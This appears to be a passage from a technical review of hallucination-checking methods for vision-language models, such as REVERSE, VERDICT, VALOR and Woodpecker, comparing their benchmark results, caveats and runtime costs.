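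| REVERSE, τ = 0.0003 | 6.1% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 26.9% |

With the higher threshold, REVERSE is clearly better than Woodpecker on COCO. On AMBER, the two tie on hallucination rate, but REVERSE mentions more of the objects that are present. REVERSE's training data include COCO images, which may help explain the difference between the two benchmarks. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on the same sources, so comparing REVERSE with LLaVA-1.5 alone is fairer. The lower threshold removes most hallucinations but also cuts coverage by nearly half.

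Going back to revise an answer does little for yes/no questions, which leave almost nothing to rewrite. REVERSE scored 601.6 on the MME hallucination subset, compared with 648.3 for LLaVA-1.5 alone. The same comparison lists Woodpecker at 366.7, but that figure appears to come from an earlier paper whose setup may differ. It therefore may not show that Woodpecker, which greatly improved the original LLaVA, harms a better VLM.

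### Three copies of the same VLM

Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, use three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to check the reasoning of a fourth. One copy judges whether the image supports a step, another whether the step follows logically, and the third whether it is relevant to the question. Each gives a score from 0 to 1. A program then moves the scores towards each other:

s_i = (average of the other adjusted scores + λ_i × original score) ÷ (1 + λ_i)

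The value λ_i sets how much of its original score copy i keeps, and is highest for the visual copy. The program accepts a step if the average adjusted score is above 0.6 and the adjusted scores differ from that average by less than 0.1, on average. With original scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, the adjusted scores are 0.80, 0.55 and 0.77. Their average is high enough, but they differ from it by about 0.11, so the step fails. Three original scores of 0.7 have the same original average, but the step passes.

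Across six benchmarks, VERDICT raised average accuracy from 66.3% to 70.2%. Simply averaging the three scores reached 68.7%, so more than half of the gain came from asking for separate scores rather than from the formula. The results also depend on the settings. On one benchmark, almost removing the 0.6 threshold raised accuracy from 59.0% to 68.7%, although 0.6 was best on the other five.

*VERDICT* reports a gain of 5.0 points on the 2D part of CV-Bench, while its earlier version reports 22.2. The gains differ mostly because the VLM alone scores 49.3% in the earlier version and 74.3% in the later one, so the larger gain is poor evidence for the method.

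The copies have the same visual weaknesses even though their prompts differ. If Qwen2.5-VL mistakes a vase for a bottle, the visual copy may accept the error, and the other two may judge the step logical and relevant. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when all the copies are confidently wrong, but they leave measuring how often this happens to future work.

### When the VLM checks the detector

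VALOR reverses the usual roles, because a VLM corrects the detector. Marsili and Gkioxari set Grounding DINO's thresholds to 0.2 so that it would return too many boxes, then had GPT-5-mini filter them in three steps:

1. Look at all the boxes on the image and remove those with the wrong label or a poor fit.
2. Look at an enlarged crop of each remaining box and remove it if the main object does not match the label.
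3. Look at the whole image again and remove duplicates.

The remaining 30,826 boxes, on 7,373 images, became training data for Grounding DINO. On a sample of 100, the score was 0.45 after the first step, 0.50 after the second and 0.75 after the third. Marsili and Gkioxari call this score precision, but it is stricter than ordinary precision because it also counts missed objects as errors. Removing duplicates helped most, which suggests that GPT-5-mini can remove the extra boxes that cause wrong counts. It cannot add a box for an object that the detector missed even at the low threshold.

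The filtering happens only during training, so the retrained detector runs without GPT-5-mini. Its accuracy on COCO rose slightly, from 48.4 to 48.7 AP. But it would be a less independent check on GPT-5-mini's captions than the original detector. If GPT-5-mini regularly accepts baseball caps as helmets, the retrained detector may learn to do so too.

### Does a detector still help stronger VLMs?

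Marsili and Gkioxari also compared models that answered from the image against models that saw only the question and wrote a program to call the detector and the other tools.

| Model | Counting, from the image | Counting, with tools | 3D questions, from the image | 3D questions, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 67.6% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.6% | 62.1% | 34.6% | 37.0% |
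| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77.6% | 65.2% | 32.5% | 43.6% |

All three models counted much better without the tools, but did somewhat better on the 3D questions with them. Replacing these models' counts with the detector's would therefore have made the counts less accurate. Giving the models both the image and the detections could still help, as GroundCount showed for small VLMs.

The newer GPT-5-mini, answering from the image, beat the full VALOR system on seven of eight benchmarks, including 84.3% to 75.9% on CountBenchQA. VALOR won only on the 3D questions, 44.0% to 40.9%, a difference of about three questions. The benchmarks are older than GPT-5-mini, so it may have trained on some of them.

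A separate detector can still be useful for showing a reader where an object is, even when the VLM counts better. In examples that Marsili and Gkioxari show, GPT-5-mini often drew boxes that were too large or in the wrong place, while VALOR's detector placed them well. Asking GPT-5-mini to draw boxes before answering raised its two counting scores by less than half a point and lowered its other six scores.

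The evidence from 2026 models is similarly mixed. Zhao and colleagues' version of Woodpecker reduced hallucinations in GPT-5.5's captions, but in *EPIC*'s audit, GPT-5.5 disagreed with most of the wrong-count verdicts from GenEval's detector. For counts, it may be better to have a strong VLM check the detector, or to have a person look when the two disagree.

### Cost and speed

The measured costs come from different tasks and hardware, so they show only rough differences.

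| Method | Extra work for each answer | Time compared with the VLM alone |
|---|---|---|
| SSAV | Four detector queries per object | 1.16 times |
| VERDICT | Three candidates for each step, with three scores each | 3.8 times |
| TIGER | Repeated checks and repairs by the VLM | 5.2 times |
| Woodpecker, Zhao and colleagues' version | Extraction, detection and rewriting | 6.4 times |

SSAV's result suggests that running a detector takes little time and that the extra language-model calls take most of it. Sinha and colleagues' figure of 3.8 is for calls run one after another, and running them in parallel would reduce it. REVERSE avoids separate models, but it backtracked at least once in 63% of AMBER descriptions. VBackChecker needs only one model, but that model has 7 billion parameters and must process every sentence. Methods that check only during training, such as SENTINEL, add no such delay.
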